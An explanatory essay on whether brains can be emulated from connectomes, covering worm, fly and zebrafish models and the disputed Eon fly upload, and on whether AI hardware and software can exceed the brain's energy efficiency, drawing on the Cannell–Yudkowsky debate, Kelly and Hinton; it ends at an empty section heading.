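No computer could follow every atom in a brain, so anyone who wants to emulate a brain has to choose a coarser level, usually neurons and their synapses, and leave out the finer detail. In January 2011, the technology writer Timothy B. Lee and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether any such level would work.

### Lee and Hanson on where to copy a brain

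Hanson said on the podcast EconTalk that people would learn to scan a brain and run the result on a computer, so that a copy of a person would cost no more than a new machine. In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, Lee answered that Hanson was treating brains like computers. A program can imitate an old games console exactly because engineers designed the console to a specification. The specification includes the result of adding two numbers, for example, but not the exact voltage in each wire, so the program can ignore the voltages. The brain wasn't designed to a specification, so a modeller has to guess which details matter. Some guesses will be wrong, and Lee expected the small errors to grow as they do in a weather forecast.

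Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that evolution had designed the brain in the sense that matters. A brain processes signals and, like any signal processor, it has far more physical properties than signals. It would be unreliable if its temperature or a vibration kept altering the signals, so a good signal processor has to prevent its other properties from interfering with them. Nothing has shaped the weather to do this. Hanson argued that copying a brain requires finding only the signals and how each part turns its inputs into outputs. He pointed out that people can still think after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug, and that 200,000 people already had artificial ears that did not simulate the biology of an ear.

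The artificial ear is a poor example of copying a nervous system. Lee observed in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* that engineers had known for over a century how to turn sound into electricity. They built the artificial ear from a description of what an ear does, without scanning a natural one, and no such description exists for the brain. Hanson answered that he needed only a decent signal-processing model of each type of cell, and that biologists already had some of these models.

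Lee also argued that knowing all the parts of a system may not be enough to calculate what it does. His example was protein folding, which is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the cases get larger. One of his readers pointed out that this concerns the hardest cases, and that the proteins in a cell do fold. AlphaFold 2's later success shows that a problem can be intractable in general and still have good solutions for the cases that occur in nature. But AlphaFold learned from many measured structures, and brain emulation has no comparable data.

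Lee thought brains were like most other natural systems and computers were the exception, because people had designed them to be easy to reason about. A reader at Futurismic (2011) took him to mean nearly the opposite, that natural things contain a "magic sauce".

Hanson's principle has an exception, because selection for a job does not always keep signals separate from everything else. A reader at Overcoming Bias brought up Adrian Thompson, who used simulated evolution to design circuits on a reconfigurable chip. The circuits worked, but they depended on stray electrical effects that a human designer would have excluded, so a copy of their logic diagram would have failed. Selection is more likely to keep signals separate when a system has to work under changing conditions, as a brain does through fevers, knocks and the constant replacement of its molecules.

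The evidence from drugs also supports both sides. People can work after a glass of wine, but a small amount of anaesthetic makes them unconscious, so the chemistry it acts on must be part of the signalling. Hanson could accept this, because he wanted only a machine that could do most jobs, and thought the equivalent of a brain on mild drugs would be good enough. Lee was arguing against a functionally equivalent copy, which is a higher standard. His comparison with the weather adds little even to that argument, because a copy that diverges from its original can still be a working brain. Weird Things made this reply at the time, using the example of identical twins who come to think differently.

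### Whether the levels come apart

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru revived Lee's doubt in 2025 with a theory they call biological computationalism. They accept that brains compute, but think brains do so very differently from digital machines. New Savanna (2025) lists three differences. First, neurons send separate spikes, but they do so within chemical and electrical fields that vary continuously. Second, processes at different scales, from molecules to whole regions, affect one another so closely that no algorithm can be separated from the tissue. The NESS (2025) explains this as the absence of any line between hardware and software. Third, a limited energy supply shapes what the brain computes and how it learns.

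The theory is about consciousness. In their summary for Research in Estonia (2026), Milinkovic and Aru conclude that people who want synthetic consciousness should look for the right kind of physical system instead of the right program. They do not claim the system must be alive or made of carbon. Austin Burgess notes that their paper contains no experiments.

SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) attributes a good objection to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau. The brain also uses spikes, fields and limited energy to control the muscles. Few people think a machine needs special matter to control an arm, so anyone who thinks consciousness does need it has to explain the difference.

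The second difference matters most for emulation. If every scale affects every other, a model that leaves out the smaller scales should go badly wrong. As with the forces and voltages in embryos, including them would take more computation, perhaps too much, but would not make emulation impossible in principle. An article in The New Atlantis raised the question of which physical properties of the brain a complete simulation could omit, and experiments have begun to provide partial answers.

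### Three results about detail

In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the spikes of a single neuron from the cortex. The network needed several layers to do this well. When they removed one type of receptor from the neuron, a much simpler network could imitate it.

This result counts against estimating how much computation a brain requires by treating each neuron as one unit of an artificial network, and Lee was right that a neuron is not like a transistor. But the result also supports Hanson, because the network predicted when the neuron would fire without containing a membrane, ion channels or receptors. The main reservation is that the "neuron" was itself a detailed computer model, so the network could not have learned anything living neurons do that the model leaves out.

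In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder tested a different kind of detail by simulating many versions of a small circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomach of crabs and their relatives. They varied the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells, and found that very different versions produced almost the same rhythm.

Because many different circuits can produce the same activity, it is easier to build a working circuit but harder to work out a particular animal's circuit from its activity. Suppose, to simplify, that the rhythm is right whenever two strengths in the circuit multiply to 12. An animal with strengths of 2 and 6 has the same rhythm as one with 6 and 2, so recordings of their rhythms would look the same. Averaging the two animals gives strengths of 4 and 4, which multiply to 16 and produce the wrong rhythm. If a drug adds 1 to the first strength in each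 animal, the products become 18 and 14, and the animals respond differently. A model can therefore fit every recording of an animal's normal activity and still fail to predict its response to a disturbance such as a drug.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the head of the roundworm *C. elegans* while recording the others. Randi's team measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not go where the worm's wiring diagram suggested. One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to cells the releasing neuron has no synapse with.

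This is strong evidence against emulating a worm from its wiring alone, but it doesn't count against an emulation that also includes chemical signals, which biologists can map. They have already identified 461 pairings of a worm neuropeptide with the receptor it activates. The worm also relies on signals outside its synapses more than most animals studied for emulation, so a wiring diagram may be a better guide to a fly or a mouse.

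### How researchers build an emulation

To build an emulation, researchers first record the neurons of a living animal while it senses and moves. The most common method is calcium imaging. The animal's neurons carry a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, and a microscope films the glow. This can cover tens of thousands of neurons or more, but usually at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to detect individual spikes in many cells. Electrodes detect every spike of the cells they reach, but they reach at most a few thousand.

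Then the researchers kill the animal and map its brain. They fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Researchers can learn little from it about which receptors a synapse has or how strong the synapse is. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can show the synapses, and researchers can label particular proteins at the same time.

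Finally, modellers choose equations for the neurons and synapses and set their parameters. The connectome determines which neurons can affect each other directly, and the recordings help determine how strongly and how fast. Modellers have to set some recordings aside to test the model.

Mapping is getting much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. Recording neural activity has also improved, but a living mammal has to survive the recording, and light does not travel far through its brain. Mapping avoids these limits because it uses dead tissue, which microscopes can image over several years. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect anyone to record every neuron in a mammal in the foreseeable future. They propose learning from small animals how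 structure determines activity, then applying those rules to connectomes of larger brains. This will work only if the rules hold across species.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by September 2025 | Cost or labour per neuron | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in several worms | $16,500 for the first map | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain; also the brain and nerve cord of one male | 19 minutes of proofreading | Most of the brain, but rarely as single cells |
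| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About $100 | 70,000 to 80,000, about once a second |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | No whole-brain figure | About 1 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | No whole-brain figure | Tiny samples in patients |

### The worm

Researchers published the first connectome of the worm C. elegans in 1986, but nobody has emulated the worm yet. That map took 15 years and combined tissue from five animals. Later maps of individual worms show that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, though mostly the same neurons touch each other. Nobody knows how much these differences matter for a simulation.

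OpenWorm, a project that volunteers and scientists began in 2011, joined a model of the worm's neurons to a simulated body that can crawl. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons send signals to the muscles but receive none from the senses. Researchers had measured the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to use many values from other species.

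BAAIWorm, from 2024, closes this loop. It simulates 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel, in a body with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag toward a chemical it senses. The modellers compared five of the simulated neurons with electrical recordings from real ones. They chose the strengths of the connections by searching for values that reproduced the activity seen in living worms but, as with the crab circuit, other values might have fitted equally well. The model moved forward badly when they removed its synapses, so it uses its wiring, but this doesn't show that a real worm's connections have the same strengths. The model also leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons, and no worm simulation in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues includes neuropeptides.

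In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next, without modeling the biology. The predictions held for about 20 timesteps, or roughly 15 to 20 seconds. From how quickly the errors fell as they added data, they estimated that predicting 180 timesteps, about two minutes, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Such a network simulates the worm's neural activity but does not emulate its nervous system, because nothing inside the network corresponds to a synapse.

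### The fly

The best evidence that wiring can be enough comes from the fruit fly. After a large collaboration published a connectome of a female fly's brain, which took 33 person-years of proofreading, Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned it into a model with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. (Shiu is also one of the authors of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which describes the results.)

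Each model neuron has a voltage that leaks back toward a resting level. Incoming spikes push it up or down, and if it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. When neuron j fires, the push on neuron i is

push = sⱼ × nᵢⱼ × W.

Here n is the number of synapses from j to i in the connectome, and s is +1 if neuron j excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. Software had used the microscope images to predict which neurons excite and which inhibit. W is the strength of a single synapse and is the same for every synapse in the brain. If a neuron receives one spike through 20 exciting synapses and another through 5 inhibiting ones at the same moment, the total push is 20W − 5W = 15W.

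Shiu and colleagues had to fit only one number, W. They set it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to sugar, water, bitter tastes and touch on the antennae, and what would happen when they silenced or activated particular cells. Of 164 predictions they could compare with experiments on real flies, 91% were correct. Experiments confirmed one new prediction, that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. A separate team later used the model to find different circuits that make a walking fly stop in different situations.

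It is remarkable that the model works at all with a single strength for 50 million synapses. In these circuits, which neurons connect to which must matter far more than the fine detail of each connection, as Hanson would have hoped. But the tests covered feeding and grooming, in which signals travel a fairly short route from the senses to the muscles, and they mostly checked whether a neuron responds or whether a behaviour needs it, not the exact timing of spikes. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas real ones are often active at rest. It treats dopamine and serotonin as if they simply excited other neurons. Its synapses never change, so it cannot learn. It also cannot represent how hunger, recent mating or the memory of a bad smell would change a fly's behaviour.

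Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) showed that researchers can sometimes build a model without recordings. They fixed the wiring of 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, then trained the unknown connection strengths until the network could detect movement in film clips. The model's cells preferred the same directions of movement as the corresponding cells in living flies, though they had not been trained to match. They did not match when the wiring was wrong or when excitation and inhibition were mixed up. The method requires researchers to know what the circuit is for, which they don't know for most of the brain.

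Measuring the connection strengths directly might also be more feasible than it sounds. Only about 0.01% of the possible pairs of neurons in the fly's brain share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues calculate that if the other pairs can be ignored, an experimenter who activates neurons and measures the effects has about 10,000 times fewer strengths to estimate. In the worm, however, the other pairs can't be ignored, because neuropeptides carry signals between neurons that share no synapse.

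### The zebrafish larva

A zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can film activity across most of its brain. One dataset, ZAPBench, covers about 70,000 neurons for two hours while a fish with its head held still reacts to moving patterns, flashes and other sights. Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the film of the brain directly. Its predictions were good one step ahead but worse over longer periods, and training it on two other fish first did not help. The network includes neither a body nor a connectome.

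That may change, because the ZAPBench team has also imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected to have its connectome in about a year. Researchers would then have both the wiring and the activity of nearly a whole vertebrate brain from one individual, and could test how much better a model predicts the activity when given the wiring.

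Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons, and 75,000 synapses between them, in the part of a fish's brainstem that holds the eyes steady. They then built a model in which each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs, with the weights taken from the number of synapses. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in recordings from 20 other fish, so at least this circuit varies little between individuals.

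Liu and colleagues put a simplified model of the fish's response to moving scenery into a swimming robot, which could then hold its place in flowing water by sight alone, as a larva does. Each unit of the model represented the average activity of a large group of neurons, not a single cell. This simplification is useful for engineering, and it shows that a rough copy can produce the correct behaviour.

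### Mice and people

Much less of the brain has been mapped in mammals. The largest mapped piece of a mouse's brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and proofreaders have corrected only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse's brain. In a human sample of about one cubic millimetre, software identified some 16,000 neurons, and people had fully proofread 104 of them.

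At $100 per neuron, the price for zebrafish, a mouse connectome would cost about $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated in shape, so the true cost with present methods would probably be higher. The images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression so far shrinks such images by a factor of up to 128, which would still leave at least 16 million terabytes. But mapping costs have been falling quickly, and software now makes far fewer tracing errors than it did a few years ago.

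Running a simulation is the easier part. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of each mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A whole mouse brain would need about 100 trillion calculations a second, which one graphics processor can do, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which is several times what one processor holds. If each human neuron needed the same amount of memory, a human brain would need 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, or roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the processors they mention. Sending spikes between that many processors fast enough is harder than the arithmetic.

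Researchers have run simulations close to this size on large clusters of graphics processors, but these are not copies of a human brain. Without a human connectome to work from, their builders generate the connections from statistical rules, and they use simplified neurons. The most detailed models of mouse cortex also rely on algorithms to infer much of their wiring. The large simulations test whether computers can handle the load. They suggest that computing power is no longer the main obstacle to a simple model of a human brain, but they do not show whether such a model would think.

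### A company's uploaded fly

In early March 2026, a co-founder of Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly. Within days, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, appeared to confirm that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Millions of people saw the posts, according to Carboncopies. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had connected an emulation of more than 125,000 neurons to a fly's body in a physics simulator, and that the emulation produced several behaviours.

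Neuroscientists objected almost at once. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon had combined existing models of the fly's brain and body, apparently without a model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The cord coordinates the legs and wings, and in a male fly it has about 33,000 neurons. A simulation without it has to use something not copied from the fly to turn the brain's commands into steps.

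In 2025, Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an artificial network to control a detailed model of a fly's body. It walked and flew much like a real fly, although the network used no connectome. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that the brain behind it is a faithful copy. *The digital sphinx*, a paper on whether a worm's brain can control a fly's body, makes the same point with a deliberately absurd model. According to a reviewer's summary in the journal eLife, that model also learned to behave convincingly after training by reward, although its biological assumptions were plainly unrealistic.

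Some of the criticism came from Eon's own advisers. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, wrote that he had advised the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence, and asked to see the publication containing that evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* adds that Hanson, who also advises Eon, reposted the comment. Andregg stood by the claim in an interview that appears on TechYes. He compared the fly to a first, minimal version of a product and said his group thought it was conscious in a limited sense. After the reporter told him what the experts had said, he conceded it was not a perfect replica.

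The original model by Shiu and colleagues had no body, so joining a whole-brain model to one is a worthwhile step. Calling the fly "uploaded" is a much stronger claim, because it suggests that the program behaves as that fly would have. Eon's critics had seen no data that tested this.

### Whether a preserved brain still holds its memories

An upload of a person would have to include the person's memories. Mapping destroys the brain, so there is only one chance to copy them, and anything the preserved tissue does not retain is lost.

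Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists in 2025 about how the brain stores long-term memories. Most agreed that it stores them mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, but respondents disagreed about which physical features a microscope would have to capture. Opinions also varied widely on whether someone could in principle read memories from a well-preserved brain. The typical respondent thought this was a serious possibility but somewhat less likely than not.

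Evidence from surgery gives some support to the optimists. During certain heart operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients usually wake with their old memories. Long-term memory must therefore be stored in something more durable than that activity. But it could depend on the state of particular molecules at each synapse as well as on the synapse's size and shape, and an electron microscope shows very little of the molecules.

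An experiment could settle whether a memory can be read from preserved brain tissue, which opinion surveys can't do. One laboratory could train some flies to avoid one smell and others to avoid another, then preserve their brains and send them to a second laboratory without saying which was which. If the second laboratory could tell from the tissue what each fly had learned, it would have read a memory. Success with flies would be only a first step, because a person's memory of a childhood holiday is presumably spread over far more synapses than a fly's dislike of a smell.

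### What a validated emulation would have to do

Zanichelli and colleagues separate the question of whether a model is an emulation from the question of whether it is accurate, which were confused in the dispute over Eon's fly. To count as an emulation, a model must contain enough of the right kind of parts. The researchers grade models on the accuracy of their wiring, the share of neurons they include, the number of cell types and chemical signals they represent, whether connections can change, and how finely they divide time. A "whole brain" has to include at least 90% of the neurons. Judging whether an emulation is accurate requires measurements from the animal. In their survey, no model scored well on every scale, and every model lacked some features entirely.

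No model should have to match an animal more closely than the animal matches itself, so one way to score accuracy is

score = agreement between model and animal ÷ agreement between two recordings of the same animal.

If two recordings of a fish under the same conditions have a correlation of 0.6 and the model's correlation with the fish is 0.54, the model scores 90%. The crab circuit shows why a model that scores well only on the kind of activity it was fitted to would still not pass. Its builders should have to fix every parameter before predicting what happens when someone silences a neuron, adds a drug or puts the animal somewhere new.

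The model also has to perform better than versions with the wrong wiring. If the same virtual body walks just as well with scrambled wiring, or with a worm's brain, then its walking does not depend on the copied connectome. These comparisons take little effort, and a company that claims to have uploaded a brain could publish them with its first video.

A copy of one individual must also resemble that individual more than it resembles others of its species. This could be tested even in flies, because each fly keeps its own habits, such as turning left more often than right. Researchers could record the habits of 20 flies, map their brains and build a model of each. Someone who had not seen the labels would then try to match each model to its fly. Guessing would match about one of the 20 correctly.

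## Whether engineered systems can outdo evolved brains without copying them

Calculators and chess programs outdo people at narrow tasks without copying a brain. Some people doubt that software can go much further, because they think evolution has already brought the brain close to the limits set by physics. They start by pointing out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single AI chip can use 1,000.

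### The energy cost of one step

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. A bit of memory can be in two states, and erasing it sets it to 0 whichever state it was in. Two possible states become one, so the memory's entropy, a measure of how many states it might be in, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which means absorbing some heat. At body temperature (310 kelvin), the minimum is

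kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules.

The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses. If each passes on a signal about once a second, a 20-watt brain spends 20 ÷ 10^14 = 2 × 10^-13 joules on each signal. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, can do about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers at 1,000 watts.

| | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10^-21 joules | 1 |
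| One synaptic event | 2 × 10^-13 joules | About 70 million |
| One operation on a B200 | 4 × 10^-13 joules | About 150 million |

This comparison is very rough, though it puts the chip and the brain surprisingly close. Nobody has counted the brain's synaptic events, and other plausible synapse counts and firing rates could easily change the estimated total by a factor of ten either way. The brain's 20 watts also keep its cells alive, and the chip's 1,000 watts leave out cooling and most of the network that connects it to other chips.

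A synaptic event also differs from a chip operation. The chip multiplies or adds two numbers exactly. A synapse is noisy and often fails to pass on its signal, but it also stores a memory, responds to the timing of earlier signals and changes as the animal learns. One synaptic event might therefore be equivalent to several operations, or much of what a synapse does might be unnecessary for thinking. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second would be enough to match what the brain can do, but warned that the science was "very far from settled". If 10^13 is enough, the B200 is already about five times as efficient as a brain, but if 10^17 are needed, the brain is about 2,000 times as efficient as the B200.

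### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Jacob Cannell, an AI engineer who has studied neuroscience, thinks the Landauer limit is the wrong standard. In *Brain Efficiency*, a post on LessWrong, he argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that a computer of its size could do, once the energy needed for reliability and wiring is included.

Heat constantly jostles the parts of a computer, so a bit held in place by energy barely above the Landauer limit is almost as likely to be wrong as right. Cannell calculates that a reliable bit needs about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), roughly 50 times the limit.

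He then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that a signal costs one bit's energy at every tile. This comes to about 10^-13 joules per bit per millimetre. His figures imply that the brain has about a billion metres of wiring, or 10^12 millimetres, and he assumes that it carries an average of 10 bits a second:

10^12 × 10 × 10^-13 = 1 watt.

Synapses add to this. Cannell compares a synapse to an analog multiplier, which represents a number by how many charged particles cross it. The particles move partly at random, so each extra bit of precision requires about four times as many. He estimates that a synapse with 8-bit precision needs around 100,000 particles, and that all the brain's synapses together need between 0.1 and 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts, so a total minimum of 1 to 2 watts leaves little room for improvement.

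He acknowledges that the 8 bits are a guess. Measurements he cites from the hippocampus suggest an average of about 5 bits, which would cut the number of particles by a factor of about 60. But most of his minimum comes from the wiring, so the guess matters less than the row of tiles.

Cannell uses the same reasoning to explain why brains are slow. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a computer's clock. An equally efficient artificial brain running a million times faster would use 10 megawatts. A smaller brain would need less wiring but would be harder to cool. If a brain's radius shrank to a tenth and its power stayed the same, its surface would reach about 900°C unless something carried the heat away.

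If Cannell is right, engineers can't expect a millionfold improvement in hardware after they match the brain, and the most efficient chips will come to resemble brains. Both predictions concern efficiency, so they don't rule out a large, inefficient machine that outperforms a person.

### Heat that physics does not require

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply from April 2023, objects to each part of this calculation. It may take one electronvolt to represent a bit reliably, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, much as an electric car recharges its battery by braking. It has to lose only the Landauer minimum. An 8-bit multiplication can also be done digitally. A digital multiplier that discards both its inputs erases 16 bits, which takes at least about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 by Cannell's method.

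Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. The reply gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Superconducting wires carry current without resistance, though they need to be very cold.

Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which, like brains, throw away the energy in each bit. He thought machines that recover that energy might never be practical at room temperature, and he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". That is a much weaker claim, because engineers can get around the limits of today's designs, unlike those set by the second law of thermodynamics.

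A contest on LessWrong then tested whether the row of tiles was right even for ordinary wires. Ege Erdil suggested calculating the heat lost in a real cable, and another entrant worked through the example of a 100-metre coaxial cable. With 1 watt going in, 0.906 watts turn into heat on the way. The signal that remains could in theory carry about 160 billion bits a second, so the loss is

0.906 ÷ (1.6 × 10^11) ÷ 100,000 ≈ 6 × 10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre.

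Cannell's lowest figure for a wire, which also assumes complex error correction, is 10^-14, more than 150 times as much. Steven Byrnes explained that the tile model is wrong because when the voltage rises at one end of a short wire on a chip, it rises along the whole wire almost at once. The wire therefore doesn't copy a bit from one tile to the next, so it doesn't have to use energy for each copy.

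The contest's organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, announced in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the model was probably invalid. The prizes rewarded new technical arguments and didn't settle the whole dispute, and the organiser still found much of what Cannell wrote about design trade-offs sensible. A thick cable isn't a fair substitute for a chip's microscopic wires, which typically lose 10^-14 to 10^-13 joules per bit per millimetre. But the cable still disproves the supposed law of physics, since that takes only one counterexample.

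Cannell's description suits an axon better than a metal wire. A nerve signal fades quickly unless the axon renews it along the way, which requires letting ions in and pumping them out again. The brain may be fairly efficient for something built from axons, but engineers can use metal or light.

### Yudkowsky on what evolution left undone

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky provoked much of this argument. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. He contrasted it with ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel and may be close to perfectly efficient. Evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to refine that enzyme and far less time to work on general intelligence.

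Yudkowsky returned to the point during the contest, in comments that spxtr, one of the winners, quoted. He noted that around 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry a single signal across a synapse, and that thousands of ions then cross the membrane and have to be pumped back. He could not see how such a system could be near the limit. Cannell's calculation offers an answer, because a synapse that represents numbers by counting particles needs many of them. That explains why this kind of synapse uses so much energy, but it doesn't show that thinking requires this kind of synapse.

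A 500,000-fold gap is at least reasonable. A synaptic event uses about 70 million times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. If any machine would have to erase 100 bits to do the same work, the gap is about 700,000-fold.

Yudkowsky also argued that one fast machine working in sequence can do things that many slow machines working in parallel cannot. In the automaton Rule 110, every row depends on the row before it, so a thousand computers can't reach the thousandth row a thousand times sooner than one can. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a rule of thumb in neuroscience holds that anything the brain does as quickly as recognising an object takes at most about 100 steps in sequence. A computer can take billions of steps a second. Today's AI systems make only partial use of this advantage, because they also do most of their arithmetic in parallel.

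His boldest claim was that the brain's software would not reach even 1% of the best possible efficiency. Cannell disagreed, arguing that the brain runs a simple, effective learning method on a large scale, and that the success of large neural networks supports this. Nobody knows the best possible efficiency for thinking, so no measurement can settle the matter. Inefficient ion pumps are weak evidence about how the brain reasons.

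*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* gives more specific reasons to think that evolution left room for engineered systems to do better, based on constraints that a data centre doesn't have. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which limits brain size. Much smaller neurons would misfire when single ion channels opened at random. Evolution also selected for having children and getting on with a group, which often takes different skills from solving problems in mathematics or engineering.

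### A thousand times the power

A machine could use more energy than the brain, even if Cannell is right that no practical machine will ever use it more efficiently. A machine running on 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's power, would use about 175,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At 10 cents each, that would cost $17,500, less than most engineers' salaries. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains.

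A commenter on Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* made the same objection, that a superintelligence could simply build "a brain the size of a factory". A biological brain can't grow much larger because the body has to feed, cool and carry it. Cannell doesn't really dispute this. In the same post he expects AI in data centres to take most of the better-paid intellectual jobs, while people remain useful as efficient general-purpose robots. He was arguing against the idea of an AI making itself vastly more efficient within hours or days.

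More computing power doesn't necessarily make a machine think faster or better. Cannell estimated that a 2021 graphics processor was fast enough to run a network the size of a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Linking 1,000 of them to get the memory would also provide enough processing power to run about 1,000 copies of the network at once, each at roughly human speed. The copies would help with work that can be divided among many workers, but less with a task like chess, where a thousand ordinary players are no match for a grandmaster.

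Efficiency still affects how many copies a company can afford and how quickly it can add more. It matters even more for a robot that has to carry its own battery.

### Kelly's argument for wet tissue

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), Wired founding editor Kevin Kelly doubts that extra power can make up for the wrong material. The Church–Turing thesis, he writes, makes all computers equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory. Real machines have neither, so two machines built very differently won't do the same thinking at the same speed. He concludes that the only way to get a very human-like thought process is to run it on "very human-like wet tissue". He adds that growing such tissue would be extremely expensive, and that the more it resembled a real brain, the more sense it would make to have a child instead.

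Kelly is right that knowing a process is computable doesn't tell us how fast a computer can run it. But an inefficient imitation can still keep up with the original, as when a laptop imitates an old games console. Whether a computer could keep up with a brain depends on how much of the brain's detail it has to copy, which Kelly doesn't estimate.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* mostly doesn't dispute this part of the argument. It grants that people might always do human-style reasoning more efficiently than silicon, but replies that a capable AI doesn't have to reason that way. Kelly makes a similar point when he compares AI to aircraft, whose propellers and fixed wings have no counterpart in nature, and calls different ways of thinking AI's main asset. His argument about tissue is therefore an objection to copying brains and gives no reason to think that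 software can't outdo them.

He separately argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists, and he sees no evidence that the limit of intelligence lies far above people. The reply is that different mental abilities tend to go together in people, which would be surprising if each came at the expense of the others. Even if trade-offs are unavoidable, an AI could give up abilities that a body needs and a computer does not, such as controlling digestion.

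### Software that outlives its hardware

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped create modern neural networks, draws a different contrast, based on whether knowledge can be moved from one machine to another. Engineers go to great trouble to make every digital chip of a given type follow the same instructions exactly, so a trained network is just a list of numbers that any suitable chip can run. Hinton calls the alternative "mortal computation", in which a machine learns to use the peculiarities of its own parts, as a brain does. Its knowledge is useless in any other machine and is lost when the hardware fails.

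Standard training doesn't suit such a machine. It uses backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed. As *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) explains, this requires perfect knowledge of the calculation that produced the error, which nobody has for a chip with unmeasured quirks. In November 2022, Hinton proposed a different method, the forward-forward algorithm. The network processes real examples and false ones, and each layer adjusts itself to respond strongly to the real and weakly to the false. This adjustment requires only a measure of the layer's own activity, not a record of what the rest of the machine did.

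Mortal machines could save a great deal of energy because they can use cheap, imprecise analog parts. But as *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) points out, nobody can copy what one has learned to millions of other machines. Jaeger treats the lack of a line between hardware and software as a mark of living cells, but an engineer could also design a machine that way.

Software has a large advantage over brains because it can be copied exactly. If 1,000 copies of a network each spend a day on different problems, and combine the changes to their connections often enough to stay similar, each copy could end up with something close to 1,000 days of experience. A surgeon with 30 years' experience can't transfer her connections to a student, because the student's brain has different neurons. She has to explain and demonstrate, and the student needs years of practice. However, copying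 also spreads any flaw in the network to every copy.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

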